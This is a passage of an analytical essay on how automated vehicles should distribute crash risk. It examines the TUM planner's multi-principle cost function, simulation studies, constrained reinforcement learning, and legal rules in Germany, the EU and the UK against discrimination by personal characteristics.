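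Lawlor extends his view to rescues in which the chances of success differ, so people who care about equal chances need not ignore probabilities. But uncertainty also weakens the reason for drawing lots. David has no chance if the rescuer gives the drug to the five, whereas the passenger has a 0.97 chance of survival even if the car always hits the barrier.

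## Combining several principles in one cost function

Every rule discussed so far has led to a result most people would reject. A designer might hope to avoid such results by combining several principles, so that each limits the others. Geisslinger and colleagues tried this in the TUM planner, whose injury model appeared in an earlier section. The planner combines average risk, equality, maximin and responsibility in one cost function, and adds an upper limit on risk.

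### From many paths to one

The planner repeats four steps throughout the drive:

1. Generate a range of possible paths from the car's present position and speed, and estimate every road user's risk on each path.
2. Sort the paths into four levels. From worst to best, these are physically impossible paths, paths that lead to a collision as planned, paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths.
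3. Calculate the cost of every path in the best level that contains any.
4. Follow the cheapest of these for one time step, then start again.

To estimate risk, a neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain that prediction is. This gives a probability of collision, p, for every moment of a path. The planner multiplies p by the harm H, which is the estimated probability of a MAIS3+ injury in that collision. It doesn't add the results for successive moments, because they concern the same possible collision. Instead it takes the highest one as road user i's risk on path u:

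Rᵢ(u) = max over time of pᵢ(u)·Hᵢ(u)

A path that keeps the car close to a cyclist for ten seconds therefore has the same risk as one that brings it equally close for one second, if the peak risk is the same.

The maximum acceptable risk matters on ordinary trips too. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner compares them by risk alone. Among paths within the limit, it also counts comfort and travel time, so the weight given to travel time affects how much risk the car imposes below the limit. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit open, suggesting the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication, but they expect people to demand considerably more safety from automated cars.

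### The four terms

For a path u and n road users, the risk part of the cost is

J(u) = w_B·J_B(u) + w_E·J_E(u) + w_M·J_M(u) − w_B·J_R(u)

where each w is a weight and the terms are

- average risk: J_B = (1/n)·Σᵢ Rᵢ
- inequality of risk: J_E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users, divided by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2
- greatest harm: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1
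- responsibility: J_R = Σᵢ rᵢ·Rᵢ, with each rᵢ at least 0 and below 1

Minimising average risk among a fixed set of people also minimises total expected harm. The greatest-harm term is the planner's version of maximin, and it ignores how likely a collision is. If a collision would give a pedestrian a 0.60 chance of serious injury, this term is 0.60 whether the collision is likely or almost impossible. Leben's maximin instead compares people's overall chances of survival.

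Geisslinger's dissertation uses three hypothetical choices to defend combining the principles. Each choice is between two options and affects two people. In each, option A is better under one principle, and option B is better under the other two. He thinks many people would find option B more intuitive.

| Principle that picks A | Option A | Option B | Cost of A, equal weights | Cost of B, equal weights |
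|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | One person has a 0.5 chance of harm 1, the other no risk | Each has a 0.5 chance of harm 0.6 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Inequality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1 | One has a 0.1 chance of harm 0.1, the other no risk | 2.00 | 0.115 |
| Greatest harm | One is certain to suffer harm 0.6, the other harm 0.5 | Each has a 0.5 chance of harm 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The last two columns, which are not in the dissertation, apply the cost function with weights of 1, an exponent of 1 and nobody responsible. The combined cost favours B in the first two choices, as Geisslinger would want. In the third it favours A, even though only one of the three principles does. A weighted sum doesn't count how many principles support an option. It depends on how large the terms are, and greatest harm is usually large because no probability reduces it. (Picking A may be no bad thing here,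 since it isn't obvious that an even chance of the worst harm is better than certainty of a lesser one.)

The inequality term causes a different problem. Geisslinger notes that risk, unlike money or donated organs, does not come in a fixed total. A car can therefore make two people's risks more equal by raising one without lowering the other. Suppose a collision would harm Ann and Bob equally. One option gives Ann a risk of 0.10 and Bob none, and another gives each of them 0.10. The second option raises average risk from 0.05 to 0.10 but lowers inequality from 0.10 to 0. If the two terms have equal weights, the planner chooses the second option, even though it raises Bob's risk and does not lower Ann's.

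This happens whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. It violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which even critics of adding up harm usually want to keep. Geisslinger recognises that using equality alone can lead to high risks for everybody, and relies on average risk to prevent this. The example shows that average risk prevents it only if its weight is large enough.

### The six-person case

In the six-person case, a collision gives a pedestrian a 0.60 chance of a MAIS3+ injury, the passenger 0.53 and the cyclist 0.80. Multiplying each number by that person's chance of a collision gives risks of 0.12, 0.53 and 0.20. The table again shows the case where the exponent is 1 and nobody is held responsible.

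| Term | Straight | Barrier | Swerve | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.033 | Swerve |
| Inequality of risk | 0.064 | 0.177 | 0.067 | Straight |
| Greatest harm | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 | Barrier |
| Average risk + inequality | 0.144 | 0.265 | 0.100 | Swerve |
| All three, equal weights | 0.744 | 0.795 | 0.900 | Straight |

The car would choose a different option under each principle. If the cost function weights the principles equally, the car goes straight, even though the total risk is 0.48, compared with 0.20 for swerving. Greatest harm has most of the influence on this choice because it differs by up to 0.27 between options, while average risk differs by less than 0.06.

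A designer can get any of the three results by changing one weight. If the weights on average risk and inequality stay at 1, the car swerves when the weight on greatest harm is below 0.22, goes straight when it is between 0.22 and about 1.73, and hits the barrier when it is above that.

The exponent γ has a similar effect. Raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, and Geisslinger uses this to bring greatest harm into roughly the same range as the other terms. He treats γ as an empirical adjustment, but setting it is also a moral choice, because with equal weights the car switches from going straight to swerving when γ reaches about 14.

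People whom no option endangers can also change the result. Suppose three more people are standing safely on the pavement. Counting them reduces the average risk of hitting the barrier to 0.059 and the inequality to 0.118, but the greatest harm stays at 0.53. The equal-weight costs become 0.720 for going straight, 0.707 for the barrier and 0.867 for swerving, so the car now hits the barrier. Geisslinger and colleagues average the terms so that their range doesn't depend on the number of road users. Averaging achieves this for each term, but the balance between average risk and greatest harm then depends on how many people are counted. The planner counts every road user it detects, so who gets hit could depend on how far its sensors reach. The three bystanders wouldn't change the result if the planner simply added up expected harm.

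The table also leaves out the sorting of paths, which could settle the choice before the planner calculates any cost. With a maximum acceptable risk of 0.15, going straight would be the only valid path. The limit applies to each road user separately, so going straight would still be valid with 400 pedestrians. The planner would presumably not choose the barrier at any limit, because driving into it is a planned collision and belongs in a lower level than the other two options.

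### People held responsible

The responsibility term reduces how much someone's risk counts if they helped create the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this seems fair and may discourage people who know that automated cars will stop from stepping in front of them.

The planner considers three sources of responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules. For each road user, the planner calculates a reachable set, which is the area they could physically and legally get to at each moment. If a cyclist could be hit only at a point outside his reachable set, for example because he would have to ride through a red light to get there, the planner assigns him responsibility for that collision. The second source is the danger that motor vehicles bring into traffic. Because they bring most of it, each carries a small responsibility that depends on its mass, whatever its driver does. The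 third is having had room to avoid the crash, as when one car runs into another from behind.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of each rᵢ to future research. They also accept that a vehicle can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

The published formulas for the discount differ. In one preprint, Geisslinger and colleagues repeat the average-risk term where the accompanying text indicates responsibility. If that formula were taken literally, average risk would cancel itself out and responsibility would have no effect. The repeated term looks like a misprint, because the version they posted in July 2022 has J_R in that place, as in the formula above.

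A more serious problem appears in both preprints. The planner divides the sum of everybody's risks by n but doesn't divide the responsibility sum. Together, the two terms multiply road user i's risk by

w_B·(1/n − rᵢ)

This is negative whenever rᵢ is greater than 1/n. Suppose the cyclist in the six-person case has a responsibility of 0.5. If the car swerves, his risk adds 0.20/6 = 0.033 to the average, but the discount subtracts 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, for a net of −0.067. Counting only these two terms, endangering him scores better than endangering nobody, and a higher chance of hitting him would score better still.

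The inequality term offsets some of this. With equal weights and six road users, raising a lone cyclist's chance of being hit lowers the cost only if his responsibility is above 0.5. With 20 road users, a responsibility of 0.15 is enough, so on a busy street a minor offence might have this effect. The preprints say that giving both terms the weight w_B prevents the planner from trying to harm responsible people for no benefit, but equal weights can't guarantee this when only one of the terms is an average.

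In his dissertation, Geisslinger describes the danger himself. A car that deliberately raised a rule-breaker's risk would be punishing him, which is not the aim. He therefore divides the responsibility term by n as well, and the factor becomes

(w_B/n)·(1 − rᵢ)

Since rᵢ is always below 1, a responsible person's risk still counts. The discount also becomes much smaller. Even if the cyclist were almost entirely responsible, the cost of swerving would fall only from 0.900 to about 0.867, and the car would still go straight. With the undivided discount, the car would swerve towards him once his responsibility exceeded 0.78.

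The corrected version counts his risk fully in the inequality term and his injuries fully in the greatest-harm term. Anyone who thinks people who cause danger should bear much more of it would find this too lenient. But it keeps the car from targeting rule-breakers, which would be a far worse mistake than being too lenient.

### What 2,000 simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenes for comparing planners. The scenes, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous, covered towns, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The team compared its "ethical" planner, with equal weights, to a selfish planner that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignores risk.

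Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's risk was similar under both, but the ethical planner put other road users at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers describe this as shifting risk from vulnerable road users to the car, and say the vulnerable users gained more than the car lost. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car, because a collision does them more harm.

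The simulated accidents supported this less clearly. When the researchers added up the harm from the collisions that occurred, the ethical and selfish planners did about equally well for people outside the car. They attribute the discrepancy partly to errors in the risk estimates and partly to the small number of accidents. The accident totals still deserve some attention because they don't depend on the planner's predicted collision probabilities.

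The test left out responsibility because the simulated traffic followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. It also accounted for uncertainty only in the movements of other road users, not for errors in detecting them or in controlling the car. According to TUM (2023), the algorithm had been validated only in simulation by then, and the next step was to try it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

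The results are reasonable evidence that a planner can protect pedestrians and cyclists better while making its passengers only slightly worse off. They don't show that equal weights are better than others, because the comparison included only one set of weights. A planner that minimised average risk alone would probably also have beaten the selfish one, so the comparison can't show that the inequality and greatest-harm terms helped. Testing more sets of weights would show how each divides risk between a passenger and a cyclist, but someone would still have to judge which division is fairest.

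### Risk as other road users see it

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) objects that the TUM planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The planner has the automated car's intended path and may correctly rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver hasn't seen the car coming. This objection about uncertainty is fairer than the study's second one, that the planner ignores how one collision can do much more damage to one party than to the other. The second objection seems mistaken, because the TUM injury model gives the lighter party the larger change in speed and uses a separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists.

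The study's planner calculates two risks for each pair of road users. The first uses the automated car's uncertainty about the other vehicle, and the second uses an estimate of the other driver's uncertainty about the automated car. An "egoistic" version minimises the first, an "altruistic" version minimises the second, and a "collective" version minimises the average of the two. All three also try to keep to the planned route and speed.

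The researchers ran these versions in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merging lanes and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. Models of what other drivers expect hardly exist yet, so they set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%, but lowered the risk cost of each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, and the combined risk cost was equal or lower. The altruistic version had the highest combined risk cost because it put the car in much more danger without consistently protecting others much better.

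Considering others slowed the cars only a little. At the T-junctions, the collective car covered about 1% less distance than the egoistic one, and the altruistic car covered up to 11% less. In one merging scene, the collective car moved into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, and dropped back to a wider gap when it was moderate or high.

These percentages describe estimated risk, not collisions. A crash between two cars involves both, so their estimated chances of being in it can differ only because the drivers know different things. The other driver's uncertainty still matters, because a surprised driver may brake or swerve. But the simulated vehicles followed fixed paths, as in the TUM test, so the study could not measure whether driving predictably prevents crashes.

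The collective version also has no terms for inequality, greatest harm or responsibility. It adds the car's risks to everyone else's and minimises the total. Its good results therefore support counting other people's risks, but not the idea that a planner needs several principles.

### Learning to keep within a cost limit

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used three of the TUM terms, with equal weights and no responsibility term, to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning. The agent earns rewards for making progress, keeping to a suitable speed and driving smoothly. The TUM terms supply a separate cost, and the agent has to maximise its reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit η. In symbols, the training looks for a policy π that solves

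max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of [reward(π) − λ·(cost(π) − η)]

The multiplier λ converts ethical cost into units of reward. It rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. The designer therefore sets η, and training finds how much progress the agent should give up for safety. The designer still chooses the weights within the cost.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the agent would normally see too few of them to learn from. Li and Okhrin made the agent more often replay moments with surprising costs or rewards. They trained it on 1,300 recorded American scenarios and tested it on 75 others. The selfish agent in the table has a cost based only on its own risk, and the standard agent has no ethical cost.

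| Cost limit | Agent | Car's own average risk | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| 0.6 | Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| 0.6 | Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | Selfish | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| 0.75 | Ethical | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | Selfish | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| 1.0 | Ethical | 0.031 | 0.099 |

At every limit, the ethical agent put others at lower risk than the selfish agent did. At the two stricter limits, it was also safer for its own passengers. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving benefits the car too, which may be true, since a car that leaves others more room has more room itself. But at a limit of 1.0, the selfish agent was safer for its passengers. The same number may be a tighter limit for the ethical agent, because its cost includes other people's risk and the greatest possible harm. If so, part of its advantage comes from stricter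 training.

The differences are small compared with the variation between scenarios. The ethical agent's risk to others at the strictest limit was 0.071, with a spread of 0.074. When Li and Okhrin removed parts of the training method, the ethical version sometimes endangered others more than the selfish one. Without the agent's memory of past moments, for example, risk to others at that limit was 0.213 with the ethical cost and 0.158 with the selfish one. A good cost function therefore does not guarantee good driving if the agent fails to learn it.

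The test was also easier than real traffic because the program predicted the paths of pedestrians and cyclists by adding noise to their true recorded paths, which a car on the road would not have.

### Strict priority instead of weights

A designer can rank the goals instead of weighting them. The program then pursues the first goal as far as possible and uses the second only to choose among options that do equally well on the first. This method is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. Li and Okhrin describe a planner of this kind, published by Hong Wang and colleagues in 2020, which ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order.

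In the six-person case, such a ranking makes the size of the risks irrelevant. Each option endangers only one group, so the car always chooses the option that endangers the lowest-ranked group. If pedestrians rank first, then cyclists, then passengers, the car hits the barrier. If passengers rank first, then pedestrians, then cyclists, it swerves and endangers the cyclist. Under the first ranking, the car would hit the barrier even if that were certain to kill the passenger and each pedestrian otherwise faced only a one-in-a-million chance of injury.

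As with leximin, exact ties are rare, so lower priorities seldom have any effect unless designers choose a margin within which risks count as equal.

Strict priority makes more sense for goals that matter incomparably more than others. The TUM planner uses it this way, sorting paths before it considers any cost, so saving time can never justify choosing a path above the maximum acceptable risk when a valid one is available. But it is hard to see why the smallest difference in one person's risk of serious injury should outweigh any difference, however large, in another person's.

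### Whether the weights carry the moral decision

The argument for combining principles is that each one fails by itself, as Geisslinger's three choices illustrate. A European Commission expert group also recommended shared ethical principles for managing risk. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the TUM planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives*, their comment was that some of the planner's principles have been taken out of context and that they directly oppose one another in certain scenarios.

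The first criticism applies to the planner's maximin term, because the term ignores probability and so differs even from Leben's version of Rawls's principle. In the six-person case, Leben's rule sends the car straight, while the TUM term alone sends it into the barrier. Results that support one rule are therefore weak evidence about the other.

Conflict between principles is less of an objection in itself. People who care about both total harm and fairness expect the two to conflict sometimes, and a weighted sum is one way to settle the conflict. But the weights are hard to choose, and the principles don't determine them. In the six-person case, some set of weights supports each of the three options, so someone could accept every argument for including the four terms and still not know where the car should go.

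Geisslinger and colleagues accept much of this. They present equal weights only as an example, and think the final values should come from a social consensus among road users. They could add that a planner with a single principle also has weights, all but one set to zero, and that someone has to choose those zeros. An explicit formula at least lets outsiders find faults such as the undivided responsibility term. Nobody could spot such a fault in a planner whose priorities were hidden in its general control settings.

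That is a good reason to write the tradeoffs down, but it doesn't show that this formula is the right way to do it. With equal weights, the only term that ignores probability has the most influence, and the car can increase one person's risk without benefiting anyone, so equal weighting isn't neutral here. The weights also mean different things in different scenes, as the example with three bystanders showed. If a company published only its weights, a cyclist would learn very little about how its cars would treat her. She would learn more from a list of what the car does in a few dozen specified cases, including some where only the number of bystanders changes.

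## Rules that forbid some tradeoffs

A program that minimises a cost function with finite weights will endanger one person to spare others whenever that lowers the total cost. In the six-person case, a program that minimises the plain total steers the car towards the cyclist if a serious injury counts for more than 0.175 of a death, even if she is riding in a cycle lane and had nothing to do with the emergency. Some philosophers and lawmakers would remove such options before the program compares totals. Philosophers call a rule that does this a constraint. The TUM planner's maximum acceptable risk is a constraint that protects everybody equally. Other constraints protect people because of where they are, or stop a program from using facts such as a person's age to decide whom to endanger.

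### Involved and uninvolved

Hübner and White argue in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car must not draw uninvolved people into a crash, even to reduce the number of deaths. For instance, it should not drive into a roadside café to save its passengers. They would still minimise harm among people who are already involved.

Philippa Foot explains why a doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one who needs all of it, but may not kill a healthy man to use his organs for five others. In her account, people have a negative right not to be harmed and a positive right to be helped, and the negative right normally comes first, however many people need help. Killing the healthy man violates a negative right, but withholding the drug from the one patient does not.

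Gogoll and Müller's argument from self-interest cannot justify this protection, because someone who is as likely to be the customer in the café as to be anyone else prefers the rule that harms the fewest people.

Hübner and White offer two definitions of "uninvolved" and do not choose between them. Under the rights definition, anyone who would be unaffected if the car took no action is uninvolved. The claims definition draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagined a trolley heading for five workmen who know the track is dangerous and earn extra for working there. A picnicker is on the other track at the invitation of the mayor, who promised it was safe. Thomson held that if the mayor is at the switch, the picnicker has a stronger claim against him than the workmen do, so the mayor should let the five die. The customer in the café resembles the picnicker because she expects to be safe and never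 entered traffic.

The cyclist is uninvolved under the rights definition because the car can reach her only by swerving, so swerving is forbidden. Under the claims definition, she is probably involved because she chose to ride in traffic and knows its dangers, so the car may count her along with everyone else.

The rights definition has a problem that Foot herself raised. She thought the driver of a runaway trolley would kill somebody whichever way he steered, so he had only negative duties to weigh and should kill the fewest. A car's program seems to be in the driver's position. Hübner and White reply that the designer, who decides in advance, is more like a bystander at a switch. That comparison is doubtful, because the designer's company put the car on the road, while a bystander had no part in putting the trolley on the track. *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, an essay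 on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, notes that the driver of a private car usually counts as doing whatever harm the car does. It argues that self-driving cars should not escape constraints on doing harm merely because it is unclear who is acting. But if somebody counts as acting, that person also acts when the car carries on into the four pedestrians.

### Safe spaces

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, considers where people are rather than whether they are involved. He thinks a car that cannot stop in time should brake and stay in its lane, and should swerve only if doing so puts nobody else at risk. He defends this by comparing cases that look alike but seem to call for different answers.

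In Lawlor's main case, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One sees a car coming, runs, and reaches the far lane in time. Five follow too late and end up in the car's path, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car can hit the five, swerve right into the runner, or swerve left into the person on the pavement. Lawlor expects that even people who would divert a trolley from five people to one will refuse to send the car onto the pavement. He explains this by treating pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands as safe spaces, which cars must not enter if that would endanger someone. He extends the protection to anyone who is where they are allowed to be. The runner has left the car's lane, so the car must not swerve into her either.

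Lawlor thinks blame would be a poor basis for a program, although it could explain the same judgements, since the five were careless. Two people blown off the pavement by a gust of wind would be blameless, but the car still shouldn't hit a third person on the pavement to avoid them. A car also can't tell somebody who stepped into the road from somebody who was pushed. In another case, a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and the car could avoid them by swerving into a cyclist in a cycle lane. The passenger did nothing wrong, but Lawlor says the motorcyclist was responsible for keeping her safe, and the car's own responsibility was to stay out of the cycle lane.

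He counts the car as a safe space for its passenger, because she is entitled to sit there and the car is driving legally. The car should therefore not go over a cliff to spare five pedestrians who have run into the road. But a safe space only limits what a car may do to reduce casualties, so it doesn't oblige a car to ram a stray vehicle heading for people on the pavement.

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen takes nearly the opposite view of passengers. He argues that people who choose to travel in a self-driving car, when they can foresee the danger to others and have a reasonable alternative, become partly liable for that danger. Other things being equal, the car should shift risk from bystanders to its users. Lawlor can reply that the passenger has broken no rule, but Kauppinen's argument doesn't depend on fault. It depends on who brought the danger into the street, and a car brings much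 more of it than a bicycle does. His condition about alternatives is difficult to program, because a car can't know that its passenger is blind and has no other way to get to work. (The TUM planner's responsibility term tries to put a number on such differences.)

Lawlor also argues that safe spaces have practical advantages. If cars never swerve into them, careful people have more control over their own safety, and everybody has more reason to be careful. The effect on behaviour is probably small because such dilemmas are rare, which is also why few motorcyclists would give up their helmets over one. Predictability is a stronger argument. Hübner and White note that other drivers can anticipate a car that never swerves into the next lane more easily than one that recalculates the best outcome.

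### The cyclist in the six-person case

Suppose a serious injury has the grade 4 weight of 0.266. Swerving then has the smallest total, and the choice depends on whom the constraint protects.

| Who has protection | Options ruled out | Choice | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | Swerve | 0.127 |
| Cyclist | Swerve | Barrier | 0.163 |
| Cyclist and passenger | Swerve, barrier | Straight | 0.186 |

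Lawlor's position is in the last row, assuming that the pedestrians have stepped into the car's lane when they shouldn't have. The rights definition also leads to the last row if we take it literally, because the passenger, like the cyclist, would be unhurt if the car carried on. The claims definition treats all six people alike and leads to the first row. Kauppinen's view fits the middle row best.

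Since going straight never has the smallest total, a designer who adopts Lawlor's rule always accepts some extra expected harm in this case. Here it is 0.059, equivalent to about six deaths in every hundred such emergencies. That extra harm matters, but it doesn't refute Lawlor, because he claims that the cyclist shouldn't have to bear the burden of avoiding it.

### The German rules and current law

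In 2016 the German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, car company executives and a bishop. The commission (2017) published twenty rules, and the eighth and ninth deal with crash dilemmas.

In Rule 8, the commission holds that decisions between one human life and another depend too much on the particular situation to be "clearly standardized" or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. In Germany, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. A programmer decides in advance, without such circumstances to consider. The rule explains why designers should be uneasy about programming these decisions but doesn't specify what they should do.

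Rule 9 is more definite and strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the rule, people who help create the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

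The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries are hard to reconcile. The commission explains that nobody knows, when the program is written, whom the car will hit. If minimising the number of victims lowers every road user's risk equally, the policy is in the interest even of the people it later kills, just as compulsory vaccination is in the interest of the few it harms. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. A general policy of minimising victims consists of what cars do in actual emergencies, so the commission can permit the policy and forbid the sacrifice only where a car reduces injuries without redirecting the danger, for instance by braking harder. The commission could not agree on what to do when several people are already in imminent danger, and recommended further study.

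Germany wrote part of this into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), requires an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce damage. If the car can't avoid damaging one protected interest or another, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weight those lives by personal characteristics. The clause does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims, so it seems to allow a car to consider how many there would be. These rules are part of a working approval system, and Parliament amended its implementing ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für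 Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), as recently as May 2026.

The EU's expert group focused on how risk is distributed, and made twenty recommendations in the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). According to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the first is that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The fifth suggests that automated vehicles adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. The recommendations do not bind manufacturers, unlike Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, the regulation forbids weighting by personal characteristics in much the same terms as the German law, and adds that the lives of people outside the vehicle must not rank below those of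 people inside.

In the UK, the Law Commission recommended in 2022 that automated vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, as Koopman and Widen report. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act addresses the overall level of safety and does not prescribe how a car should choose between people.

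### The motorcyclist with the helmet

A ban on using personal characteristics is easy for a regulator to apply to a program that ranks people by age, but much harder to apply to one that only predicts injuries.

The helmet case, which Kirkpatrick raised against maximin, shows why. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, a planner that minimises injury steers towards the one wearing a helmet. (In the version that Zócalo Public Square credits to Noah Goodall, the car can also hit a truck and only slightly injure its own occupant, so the planner would do that instead.)

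A car can end up steering towards people who wear helmets even if no designer writes a rule telling it to. The harm model has to account for how well each person is protected, and a helmet is protection, like a seat belt or an airbag. The car still penalises people for their caution, exactly as it would under such a rule, which seems particularly unfair where the law requires helmets.

Designers could remove helmets from the model's inputs so that the two riders get the same score and the car doesn't steer towards the careful one. But other inputs can carry the same information. If a model learned from crash records that riders in padded, high-visibility clothing die less often, it would still steer the car towards cautious people. The hospital software that ranked patients by predicted cost disadvantaged Black patients even though it didn't use race. Regulators enforcing a ban therefore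 have to read the list of inputs and also test what the car does, for example by changing only the rider's clothing in a simulated crash.

### Whether fragility may count if age may not

Suppose a car must hit either a 30-year-old, who would have a 0.10 chance of dying, or a 75-year-old, who would have a 0.30 chance. A planner that uses these figures to minimize expected deaths always hits the younger person, which gives 0.10 expected deaths. If a strict ban keeps the planner from using age and it tosses a coin instead, the expected number of deaths doubles to 0.20.

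Leben's test, which allows a trait if it affects survival, would let the car use the figures. On this view, the planner counts each death as 1 and uses age only to predict more accurately who will die, so it doesn't treat the older person's life as more valuable. A planner that weighted deaths by the years people have left would use age to value lives, and would usually favour the younger person. Surveys in which people prefer to spare the young also concern the value they put on a life. One could therefore forbid weighting lives by age but still allow age in the prediction.

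Official guidance gives this position some support. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wants cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and the EU group wants them to reduce inequalities in risk, both of which require a car to recognise who is vulnerable.

On the other side, the 30-year-old's chance of death doubles, from 0.05 to 0.10, because of something she can't change. The car would also rely on age averages, although she may be frail and the 75-year-old may be very fit. Rule 9 lists "physical constitution" alongside age, so it seems to forbid using fragility as well. Leben's test excludes race only if race makes no difference to survival. If a study found that women die more often than men in the same collision, his test would require the car to hit the man, which many supporters of the bans would reject.

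The commission's reasoning about vaccination suggests a way to separate these traits. Suppose someone faces the dilemma above twice, once at 30 and once at 75. The two risks add up to 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 if the car ignores age, and 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 if it uses age. Everyone who reaches old age therefore gains from the rule that seemed to discriminate against them when they were young, although people who die early do not. The same isn't true of sex or permanent disability, because most people stay in the same group all their lives. By this test, age is easier to defend than sex as an input to a harm model, although the bans treat the two alike.

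One compromise is to distinguish only between categories of road user, as the TUM injury model does with its separate curves for vehicle occupants and for pedestrians and cyclists. A car has to recognise these categories anyway to predict how people will move, most people belong to several of them in an ordinary week, and they capture a large part of the difference in vulnerability. This looks like the best compromise because it protects unprotected road users without guessing at anybody's age or sex. It doesn't completely remove the helmet problem, because a planner that can recognise vehicle models would still favour hitting the one with the best crash rating. Designers should therefore leave that information out too.

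### When every option breaks a constraint

Constraints work best when at least one option breaks none of them. If the barrier in the six-person case were an empty gravel bed that hurt nobody, the car would steer into it under every rule discussed so far. Keeling (2018), in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*, draws on the legal doctrine of necessity for a partial answer to crash dilemmas, and argues that utilitarians, contractualists and deontologists can all accept it. But a widely accepted principle may rule out few options. The Pareto principle, for example, excludes nothing in the six-person case, because each option endangers different people.

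Now suppose the four pedestrians are on a marked crossing. Lawlor counts crossings as safe spaces, so all six people are where they are entitled to be, and every option either sends the car into somebody's protected space or sacrifices the car's occupant. His instruction to brake and stay in lane still gives a definite answer, but it loses its main justification because the pedestrians now have the same protection as the cyclist. He could say that staying on course is less objectionable than swerving, but that reintroduces the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which Foot thought didn't help a driver.

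When negative duties conflict, Foot's answer is to do the least harm. The car's choice between the barrier and the cyclist would then depend on how much weight a serious injury gets, as it did under the plain total. In such cases, designers who adopt a constraint still have to choose a measure of harm and a way to add it up.

### When each option imposes only a small risk

Lawlor discusses a case, adapted from Nyholm and Smids, in which a truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.90 chance of colliding with the truck, which would give each passenger a 0.40 chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 0.10 chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 0.10 chance of dying. Staying in lane leads to 5 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 1.8 expected deaths, and swerving leads to 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

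Lawlor suspects that most people's first thought would be to swerve, but he thinks the car should stay in its lane. He accepts that a car may impose a negligible risk, but says that a 1% chance of death is far above that. He argues that a surgeon may not, without consent, subject a healthy man to a procedure with a 1% chance of killing him in order to save five other patients, and he sees no difference large enough to let the car impose the same risk on a pedestrian.

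The cases differ partly because the surgeon can ask the man, who can refuse, whereas nobody can ask the pedestrian. Traffic also already exposes everyone to risks from others without their individual consent, and a pedestrian who accepted a rule of swerving at these odds would benefit from it whenever she travelled by car. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people would have a 0.30 chance of death if the car stayed in lane and less than a 0.002 chance if it swerved. Lawlor could answer that the same arithmetic supports the compulsory operation, so shared benefit alone can't distinguish the two cases. Even so, his rule allows 180 times as many expected deaths to spare one person a 1% risk, which seems much harder to justify than refusing to kill one person for certain.

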